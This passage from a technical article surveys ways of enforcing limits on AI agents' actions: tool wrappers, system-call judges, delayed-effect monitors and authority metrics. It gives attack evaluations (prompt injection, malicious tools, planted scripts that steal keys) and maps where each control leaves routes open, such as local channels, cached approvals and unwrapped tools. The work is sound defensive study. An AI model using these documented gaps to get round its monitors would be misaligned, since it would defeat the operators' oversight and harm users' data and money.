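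All four properties apply only to actions that reach SoundGate. Khan therefore adds other controls to catch tools that skip it:

| Control | What it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper around each tool | Actions by every tool that a developer has wrapped | Any tool that the developer forgot |
| Code checker | Warns about direct calls to known action functions | Calls the program chooses while running, and code inside other people's libraries |
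| Network namespace with no outside connection | All outside network traffic from the tool's process | Shared files, shared memory and messages between local programs |
| Kernel hooks on network calls | Traffic to any address except SoundGate's | The same local channels |
| Kernel filters on files and local channels | File writes, local sockets and shared memory | Any channel the operator hasn't restricted, and flaws in the kernel |

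When a developer forgets a wrapper, the kernel-enforced network controls make the tool fail the first time it tries to connect, so the developer finds the mistake. If the system relied only on wrappers and the code checker, the action would go ahead, perhaps unnoticed.

Both network controls let the tool's process contact only SoundGate. This was enough for Khan's confined tests, which used scripted agents and needed no outside service. A real email tool couldn't send its message even after SoundGate released the request. A component outside the confinement would have to send the message and refuse any request that SoundGate hadn't released.

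In tests with four models, unapproved actions occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs without SoundGate and in none with it. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of them, Llama 3.3 70B for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and a DeepSeek model for none. Without SoundGate, the framework allowed the action whenever a model requested the risky combination of calls, so these figures measure how often each model requested it. With SoundGate, the design guaranteed a count of zero, as in Uppala's experiment, because every action went through the gate and the operator rejected it.

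Khan chose tasks that were likely to trigger the problem, so it may be rarer in ordinary work. In customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark by other researchers, none of 71 batches of calls combined a consequential action with a harmless lookup. But GPT-4o requested several changes at once in 9 of its 52 batches. When Khan gave it tasks with two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it requested both together in all 500 runs.

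To test whether SoundGate makes agents less useful, Khan ran 20 τ-bench conversations with it and 20 without. SoundGate released all 20 legitimate changes and added about 1.1 milliseconds to each. The results differed on eight tasks, three of them in SoundGate's favour. Khan attributes these differences to randomness in the models, which is probably right, but 20 conversations are too few to rule out a small loss of usefulness. The test also approved every change immediately, so it leaves out the wait for a person's approval, which is the largest delay in practice.

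Khan also checked the decision logic with formal methods, including a search of nearly 75 million states in a model of that logic. Randomised testing and model checking exposed two bugs, one of which could release the same action twice. This is good evidence that the gate meets Anderson's third requirement, that a monitor be verifiable. The checks cover the gate's decisions but can't prove that every tool uses the gate.

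### AgentBouncer: system calls judged by a model

A program must go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to the network. Each such request is a system call, so a check on system calls covers both a script's actions and a built-in tool's.

The idea is much older than AI agents. MIT's *6.1810 2025 Lecture 7* (2025) describes a web browser that used a program called Ghostscript to display documents, even though a document could make Ghostscript read or write other files. In *Traps and Pitfalls*, Garfinkel (2003) drew lessons from several attempts to build a sandbox that intercepts system calls. Garfinkel considered the method powerful but warned that implementers who overlook its pitfalls can produce a tool that is easy to circumvent. For instance, symbolic links can redirect a file request almost anywhere, so checking a file's name helps only if the kernel then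 opens the file that the check assumed. The subject is still open, and Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues (2025) proposed further solutions in *Clair Obscur*.

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) applies the method to coding agents. The kernel pauses a running tool's system calls until AgentBouncer allows or denies them. In one example, a malicious tool checks a code change as advertised, then quietly deletes a system password file. The tool call looks harmless, but the deletion needs its own system call, which AgentBouncer can deny without stopping the rest of the tool.

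A system call for a network connection contains little more than an address. AgentBouncer therefore forces outside traffic through a proxy, which decrypts web requests and reads their full URLs and content. AgentBouncer always allows connections within the same machine, assuming they can't carry data out. But they could if a local program outside AgentBouncer's control forwards requests, as the package service did in the OpenAI incident.

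Asking a model about every system call would be far too slow, so AgentBouncer first tries three shortcuts:

1. It looks for an earlier decision on the same request in the current run (the exact cache).
2. It checks a standing list of 60 patterns that are acceptable in any task, such as running system programs.
3. It looks for an earlier approval that covers a whole folder or group of web addresses (the promotion cache).

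If none of these applies, a model decides. It receives the user's task, the current tool call, the agent's stated reason for the call and the request itself. It refuses anything unsafe, and the less necessary a request seems, the more certain the model must be that it is safe. The model can extend an approval to a whole folder, so a test that creates hundreds of temporary files needs only one decision.

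A task involved 28,167 decisions on average, and the model made 7.8 of them. Joos and Pradel estimate that without the list and the caches, judging one task would take about 25 hours and cost $13.

The caches also create a risk, because circumstances can change after an approval. In one run, the model let a harmless command read a processor setting and extended the approval to the whole system folder containing it. A malicious tool later read a different setting in that folder without a new decision. A program could also change a script after the model had approved running it, although the script would still need permission for any new file or network request. Caching errors accounted for only 2 of the 340 attacks in the evaluation.

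Joos and Pradel built those attacks from 85 goals, such as stealing credentials or deleting system files. They tried each goal in four ways: through a prompt injection, a malicious tool, a planted script and a poisoned code repository. During these attempts, the agent was working on real software issues from SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks solved with no attack |
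|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| AgentSpec (fixed rules for tool calls) | 28.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama Guard (a safety classifier) on the first prompt | 84.1% | 75.3% |
| Llama Guard on every tool call | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| Drift (compares calls with a plan) | 83.5% | 67.1% |
| AgentSentinel (stops processes after a bad event) | 33.8% | 76.5% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% |
| AgentBouncer without its model | 0% | 8.2% |

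Drift missed every attack by a malicious tool because nothing in the tool call looked wrong. AgentSentinel had better information, but in 24 attacks it stopped the process only after the full damage was done. AgentBouncer added 47 seconds and about a third of a cent to an average task that otherwise took a minute, and AgentSentinel added 4.5 times as much time. Differences of a few points in tasks solved mean little because there were only 85 tasks without an attack.

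The last row of the table shows the model's effect. The standing list alone blocked every attack, but it also stopped the agent from editing the project. The model's approvals make AgentBouncer usable but also let through almost all of the successful attacks. Most of those involved something ambiguous, such as reading a possibly sensitive file. In another group of 20 attacks, a program tried to add malicious code to a file that runs whenever a shell starts. The model could identify the file but not what the program would write, and 5 of the attacks succeeded.

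Replacing GPT-5.6 Luna with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as both agent and judge reduced successful attacks to 7.7%. But the attackers in these tests weren't trying to get around AgentBouncer itself, so the results provide little evidence about the kind of circumvention that concerned Garfinkel.

### Kairos: holding an effect until its consequences appear

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (*KAIROS*, 2026) put the whole agent in a small virtual machine. Their monitor, Kairos, runs outside the virtual machine, on the host computer. Every change to the project folder and every network request has to pass through Kairos, whether it comes from a tool or from a script the agent wrote.

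Kairos decides most cases immediately by applying a written policy. It refuses anything the operator has forbidden. It releases an effect if the values that control it, such as the recipient of a message, come from a trusted source and the destination is allowed to receive the data. It sends the remaining cases to a second model or a person, and can often hold the effect while the agent keeps working.

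Suppose an online setup guide tells the agent to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. The guide isn't a trusted source, but plenty of legitimate guides ask for the same thing. Kairos puts the script in a temporary copy of the project, which the agent uses as if it were the real one. When the agent saves a version, the script runs and tries to send the user's private key to a stranger. Kairos blocks the request, and the attempt gives the second model good reason to discard the script before it reaches the real project.

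A monitor that must answer immediately can't make this distinction. Its answer depends only on the earlier events, σ, and the proposed effect, *e*:

answer = *d*(σ, *e*)

If a harmless guide and a malicious one produce the same σ and *e* as far as the monitor can tell, it has to treat them alike. It either breaks legitimate setups or lets the malicious script in. By holding the effect, Kairos can also consider τ, the events that follow:

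answer = *d*(σ, *e*, τ)

The harmless script runs some tests during τ and the malicious one tries to send a key, so the answers can differ. The theory Hempel and colleagues draw on generalizes this. A monitor that can only allow or deny events can enforce only rules whose violation is evident from the events so far. A monitor that can suppress an event and insert it later can enforce strictly more rules.

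GitHub's Safe Outputs holds an agent's proposed pull requests until the agent finishes, and Railway holds a deletion for 48 hours at the target service. Kairos extends the idea to ordinary file changes and web requests when it can. If the agent only needs to know that a request succeeded, Kairos can give it a stand-in reply and send the real request later, but if the agent needs to read the response, Kairos has to decide whether to allow the request before sending it.

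Holding effects also helps only if the event that reveals harm happens in time. A planted script that does nothing until the following week would look harmless when the task ended. The prototype can hold only one group of effects at a time, so a new uncertain effect can force an early decision on the previous ones. Kairos also can't erase a stand-in reply from the agent's context, so if it later blocks the action, it has to tell the agent that the action never happened.

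Kairos deliberately leaves one route open, to the company that provides the agent's model. It records this traffic but always releases it, on the assumption that the provider won't collude with an attacker. The January upload of files from Cowork to an attacker's account needed no collusion, and Kairos would apparently let it through unless an operator added a check on the account.

Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo, which has 97 simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks and 629 prompt-injection cases. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, Kairos reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.0% to 2.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 85.1% of tasks with Kairos and 82.7% with no defence. With Progent, which writes rules for tool calls based on the task, 11.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 78.2% of tasks. With CaMeL, which fixes the agent's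 program in advance, 0.2% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 38.0% of tasks.

The researchers also tried refusing everything the policy couldn't approve. About as many attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 42.7% of tasks. As in AgentBouncer, the fixed rules provided most of the security and the second model restored most of the usefulness. Here the model's approvals didn't measurably reduce security.

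Kairos performed less well on AgentDyn, where the agent discovers what to do as it goes along. Successful attacks fell from 37.8% to 1.7%, and performance without an attack hardly changed. But under attack the agent completed only 37.1% of tasks with Kairos, compared with 55.5% without a defence, partly because later steps depended on effects that Kairos was still holding. On AutoDojo, where the attacker rewrites injections to beat the defence, 8.8% of attacks succeeded against Kairos, slightly more than the 7.7% against Progent. The successful attacks used tasks that required the agent to follow a document, and the second model treated the document's instructions as the user's.

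The second model increased token use by 18% without attacks and 34% with attacks. The boundary itself added about 2 milliseconds to each file operation and 1 millisecond to each web request.

A serious limitation of the attack results is that these benchmarks only simulate their tools. There was no real file or network boundary to monitor, so the researchers connected Kairos to the tool calls through an adapter. The policy also specified which part of each call was the destination and whether the action was reversible. The results are good evidence for the decision method when an action's meaning is clear, but they don't show whether the virtual machine catches every route or how well Kairos would decide with only raw file changes and web requests.

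### Coverage and meaning

That limitation reflects a trade-off between all four designs. As with the office agent's email, a check closer to the hardware covers more routes but has less information about what an action means. Hempel and colleagues call this a "semantic gap" and acknowledge that their policy can express only some of the rules that a tool policy can.

| Design | What makes the check unavoidable | Information about an action | What it can miss |
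|---|---|---|---|
| ARM | The operator removes every route around the proxy | The tool, its labelled fields and the source of the data | Other tools and servers, and what a program does after a call starts it |
| SoundGate | Wrappers, backed by kernel controls | The action's identity and whether it needs approval | Unwrapped tools, or local channels if only the network controls are on |
| AgentBouncer | The kernel pauses system calls from tools | The operation and file or web request, with the task and tool call | The content of file writes |
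| Kairos | The virtual machine has no other path to the project or network | File changes, web requests and the events around them | Misuse of the model provider's service, and delayed harm |

AgentBouncer and Kairos recover some of the missing meaning by giving a model the user's task and other context. An attacker can influence part of that context, so neither design lets the model overrule a fixed refusal. But neither evaluation included any fixed refusals, because the researchers didn't want to tailor their systems to known attacks, so the models could approve anything that reached them. In real use, an operator who knows that something must never happen should forbid it with a fixed rule instead of leaving the decision to the model.

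In the PocketOS case, SoundGate's network controls would have blocked the deletion, along with every other direct request to Railway. AgentBouncer and Kairos would probably have referred the deletion to a model, which might have been no better than a human approver at recognising the production database from the volume's ID.

Hempel and colleagues consider tool checks and boundary checks complementary. For the support agent's $50 refund limit, the wrapper would check the amount, and the boundary would only have to block every other connection from the agent to the refund service. The boundary can do this without any information about what a refund is.

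## How to test what a restriction covers

Asking the agent to do the forbidden thing usually tests only the route that whoever wrote the restriction had in mind, such as the office agent's mail tool. A better test starts from the forbidden effect. The tester lists the routes to it, notes which controls apply to each route, tries a harmless version of each, and checks what actually changed.

### A £100 refund limit

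Suppose a company's support agent must not issue refunds above £100. The wrapper on its refund tool rejects any larger amount. The agent also has a shell and a general payments tool that can make refunds and new payments. A developer saved a key for the payment service in a configuration file that the shell can read.

A rule worded as "No refunds above £100" might permit two refunds of £60 for the same order, and it might not cover an ordinary payment to the customer. If the company wants to limit the money returned, the forbidden effect is the agent returning more than £100 to a customer for one order. The tester can then list six routes and compare three controls: the existing check, removing the saved key, and a cap at the payment service on total refunds per order.

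| Route | Refund tool's £100 check | Key removed from the agent's environment | Refund cap at the payment service |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large refund through the refund tool | Blocked | No effect | Blocked |
| Several small refunds through the refund tool | Missed | No effect | Blocked |
| Refund through the payments tool | Missed | No effect | Blocked |
| New payment through the payments tool | Missed | No effect | Missed |
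| Refund from the shell with the saved key | Missed | Blocked | Blocked |
| New payment from the shell with the saved key | Missed | Blocked | Missed |
| **Uncovered routes after adding this control** | **5** | **3** | **1** |

Removing the key blocks both shell routes, as long as the shell can't get another one. The two tools still need a key, so their wrappers have to run where the agent's programs can't read it. The agent's environment then no longer needs to contact the payment service, so the operator can block that connection in case someone later saves another key there.

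The cap blocks two more routes. It has to count all refunds for an order together, because if each key had a separate cap, an agent with two keys could refund £100 with each. If managers may approve larger refunds, they need an exemption that the agent can't use.

The remaining route is a new payment, which the service doesn't count as a refund. The company could include such payments in the cap or remove the payments tool's permission to pay customers.

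The count is useful for comparing the same list of routes before and after a change. It doesn't measure risk, because another tester might divide the routes differently and an agent needs only one route that works.

### Attempting each route

The tester can create a £150 order in a test account at the payment service, then try to refund £101 or make two £60 refunds. A script is the best way to send these requests because a model may not try a particular route, as happened in Li and colleagues' network experiment with Claude Code.

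The tester judges the result from the payment service's records. If they show that £101 left the account, the restriction failed, even if the agent reported a refusal. If no money moved, the tester still has to confirm that the request reached the control, since a mistyped order number would also prevent the refund.

The tester should also try a permitted refund of £50. If that fails too, the control may be broken, and its refusal of the larger refund is weak evidence that it can apply the limit.

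DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails*, an October 2026 article by the developer Markus Eisele, describes both kinds of mistake. Eisele wanted Bob Shell, IBM's coding agent, to change a web application's source code and tests but not its configuration, so he set up a hook to check the path of every edit. The agent made the right changes and the test passed, but the tool calls showed that neither edit had gone through the hook. Eisele had attached it to the tool for writing files, but the agent had used the tool for applying patches.

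Both edits were permitted, so checking only the files would not have revealed the gap. Eisele then extended the hook to four editing tools, and it blocked an edit to a permitted file. The hook looked for the tool's arguments in a field that wasn't there, so it blocked the call without checking the path. Despite this fault, the hook would have passed a test of only forbidden edits.

After Eisele fixed the input format, permitted edits went through. Shell commands remained outside the hook, as Eisele acknowledges.

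### AuthorityLens: who has to take part

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to whole products. It starts with a fixed list of outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace or reading a credentials file. For each outcome, it looks for the smallest set of parties, which it calls principals, that can together cause it. A principal can be the user who approves requests, the agent that carries them out, or another model that reviews them.

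A set of parties is sufficient if the system's rules let its members bring about the outcome without anyone else. It is also minimal if removing any member would make it insufficient. Let *m*(*x*) be the size of the smallest sufficient set for outcome *x*. Chen and colleagues then define two measures of a system:

- **System Authority** is the number of outcomes the system can achieve, divided by the number on the list.
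- **Authority Separation** is the average of *m*(*x*) over the outcomes it can achieve.

In the refund example, *m* starts at 1 because the agent can return more than £100 alone. It stays at 1 when the company reduces the uncovered routes from five to one, and changes only when the last route is closed. If a larger refund then needs both the agent and a manager, *m* becomes 2. If nobody can make a larger refund through the system, that outcome is excluded from the average.

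The researchers' list has 599 outcomes in 46 categories, including files, networks, identity, databases and software delivery. They evaluated 13 configurations of Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, by inspecting source code and running experiments with synthetic data. The experiments supplied approval decisions as inputs, so they tested where approval was necessary but did not measure how wisely people gave it.

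| Configuration | Outcomes achievable | Achievable by the agent alone | Authority Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, asking the user or a model reviewer | 597 | 318 | 1.467 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 599 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 537 | 1.000 |
| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 79 | 1.857 |
| Gemini CLI, default with model review | 552 | 11 | 2.837 |
| Gemini CLI, "Yolo" mode | 552 | 545 | 1.013 |

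Codex's full-access mode made only two more outcomes possible than the other modes, but it let the agent achieve all 599 without anyone's agreement, compared with 318 in the other modes. The choice of mode mainly determines whose agreement the agent needs. An operator who wants to rule out an outcome, even if the user approves it, should check whether the system can achieve it at all.

OpenCode's Plan mode restricts the built-in editing tools but keeps the shell, so it allowed the same outcomes as the ordinary Build mode. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell, and only 76 outcomes remained.

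A third measure, Principal Authority, gives each party a score for each outcome. The score is 1 if the party can achieve the outcome alone, 1/2 if its smallest minimal set has two members, 1/3 if that set has three, and 0 if the party has no necessary part in any set. The final score is the average over the whole list. For Codex's agent in the mode that asks the user, this gives:

(318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764

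This measure shows whether an extra agent acts as a check on the main agent or merely has the same powers. Codex's sub-agents also scored 0.764, and they didn't reduce the main agent's score because each could act independently. In OpenCode, even the helper meant for exploring code could achieve all 537 outcomes alone. But adding a model reviewer to Gemini CLI's Yolo mode reduced the main agent's score from 0.916 to 0.468, because most actions now needed both the agent and the reviewer.

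A reviewer can also act without the main agent. Codex's model reviewer could achieve 134 outcomes this way, so an operator has to restrict the reviewer's access as well.

Chen and colleagues also found that checks on individual commands in Codex and OpenCode could miss a restricted operation when it reached the shell in another form. In Codex, this let the agent delete files inside the workspace without review, but the sandbox still stopped it from deleting files elsewhere without approval. OpenCode had no such sandbox, so its agent could delete files outside the workspace without approval. They reported the problems privately to both projects in September.

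If the evaluation misses a route, the system can look safer than it is. An extra route can only make an outcome easier to achieve, so the true System Authority may be higher than the measured value, and the true *m* for an outcome may be lower. Principal Authority can be wrong in either direction, because a new route can raise one party's score and make another party unnecessary.

The averages also weight all 599 outcomes equally and count a careless reviewer as a full participant. An outcome that needs two parties may be only slightly harder to achieve than one that needs the agent alone, given how many permission prompts Claude Code's users approved.

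### Settings that fail silently

A restriction can appear in a settings file and have no effect. Companies control Copilot through `managed-settings.json`, which can, for example, stop users from turning off approval prompts. Copilot fetches the file when a user signs in and refreshes it hourly, according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026).

In September 2026 GitHub released a validator for this file. *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, a guide to testing agent policies by the consultancy Convective, quotes GitHub's explanation that malformed JSON and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced." The file is written in JSON, a text format in which one missing comma can make the whole file unreadable. Without a validator, an administrator could save a broken file, see the right rules in it and assume they applied.

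A valid settings file may still not reach everyone. GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* explains that when a company distributes the file itself, the policy doesn't restrict machines that don't receive it. People with Copilot licences from more than one organisation may also need to select the right organisation for billing before its settings appear.

Support varies between products too. At first, only VS Code and Copilot CLI enforced the file. When GitHub extended it to the Copilot app and cloud agent in July, GitHub (2026) described any client outside the policy as a gap. GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* lists narrower gaps that remained in November:

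- In VS Code, detailed permission rules apply only to Copilot sessions that use a component called Agent Host.
- For the cloud agent, the MCP allowlist doesn't cover servers that a repository defines in a custom agent profile.
- If a company lets teams override its sandbox settings, a team's version replaces the entire default, including any restriction the team forgot to copy.

The same setting can also behave differently depending on how the company delivers it. If the company turns on the sandbox through GitHub's server, Copilot CLI may continue without it on a machine that doesn't support sandboxing. If the company turns it on through device management, sandboxed commands fail instead. An additional setting, `failIfUnavailable`, makes Copilot stop all model and tool activity when it can't enforce a required sandbox.

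If an administrator enters an unrecognised value for the setting that disables bypass mode, Copilot CLI logs the problem and disables the mode anyway. Other settings may not fail safely, so the test should include a machine where the control can't start.

Before distributing a policy file, administrators should place it on one machine and run Claude Code's status command to see whether it has loaded, Anthropic advises. This is a sensible first check, but settings screens can be incomplete. The Copilot app, for instance, displays a user's repository settings instead of the complete managed policy. The administrator still needs to attempt a forbidden action and check whether it changed anything.

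### Missing routes and later changes

The refund table lists only the six routes the tester thought of. The payment service's records can help find others, because a refund that matches no call in either tool's log was made by another route. This comparison finds a route only after someone has used it, so the company should also search for every credential that permits refunds, including ones it created for people or scripts.

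The tester can also run the agent with a real model, assign it a task that calls for a £150 refund in the test account, and watch what it tries after the first refusal. The tester then adds any unexpected attempt to the table as a new row. If the agent gives up, the other routes still need testing.

A new tool can also make an old test incomplete. Eisele's hook covers four editing tools by name and would miss a fifth. Once a company has set any permission rule, Copilot's managed settings reduce this problem by requiring approval for supported operations that match no rule. Kernel-level controls can go further by blocking routes that nobody listed, as SoundGate's network restrictions do for tools that a developer forgot to wrap.

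Settings can change without anyone editing the agent's policy. According to Convective, Copilot features that a company had left unconfigured, including access to MCP servers, began to follow the company's global default on 22 October 2026. A test from September might therefore have covered an agent with fewer tools than it had after the change.

Convective recommends keeping the forbidden attempts in a script and running them after every change. The script tests only the routes it contains, so someone has to update it when the agent gets a new tool, credential or network destination. Each result should include the date, product versions, active settings and routes tried, so that a later tester can tell which results still apply.
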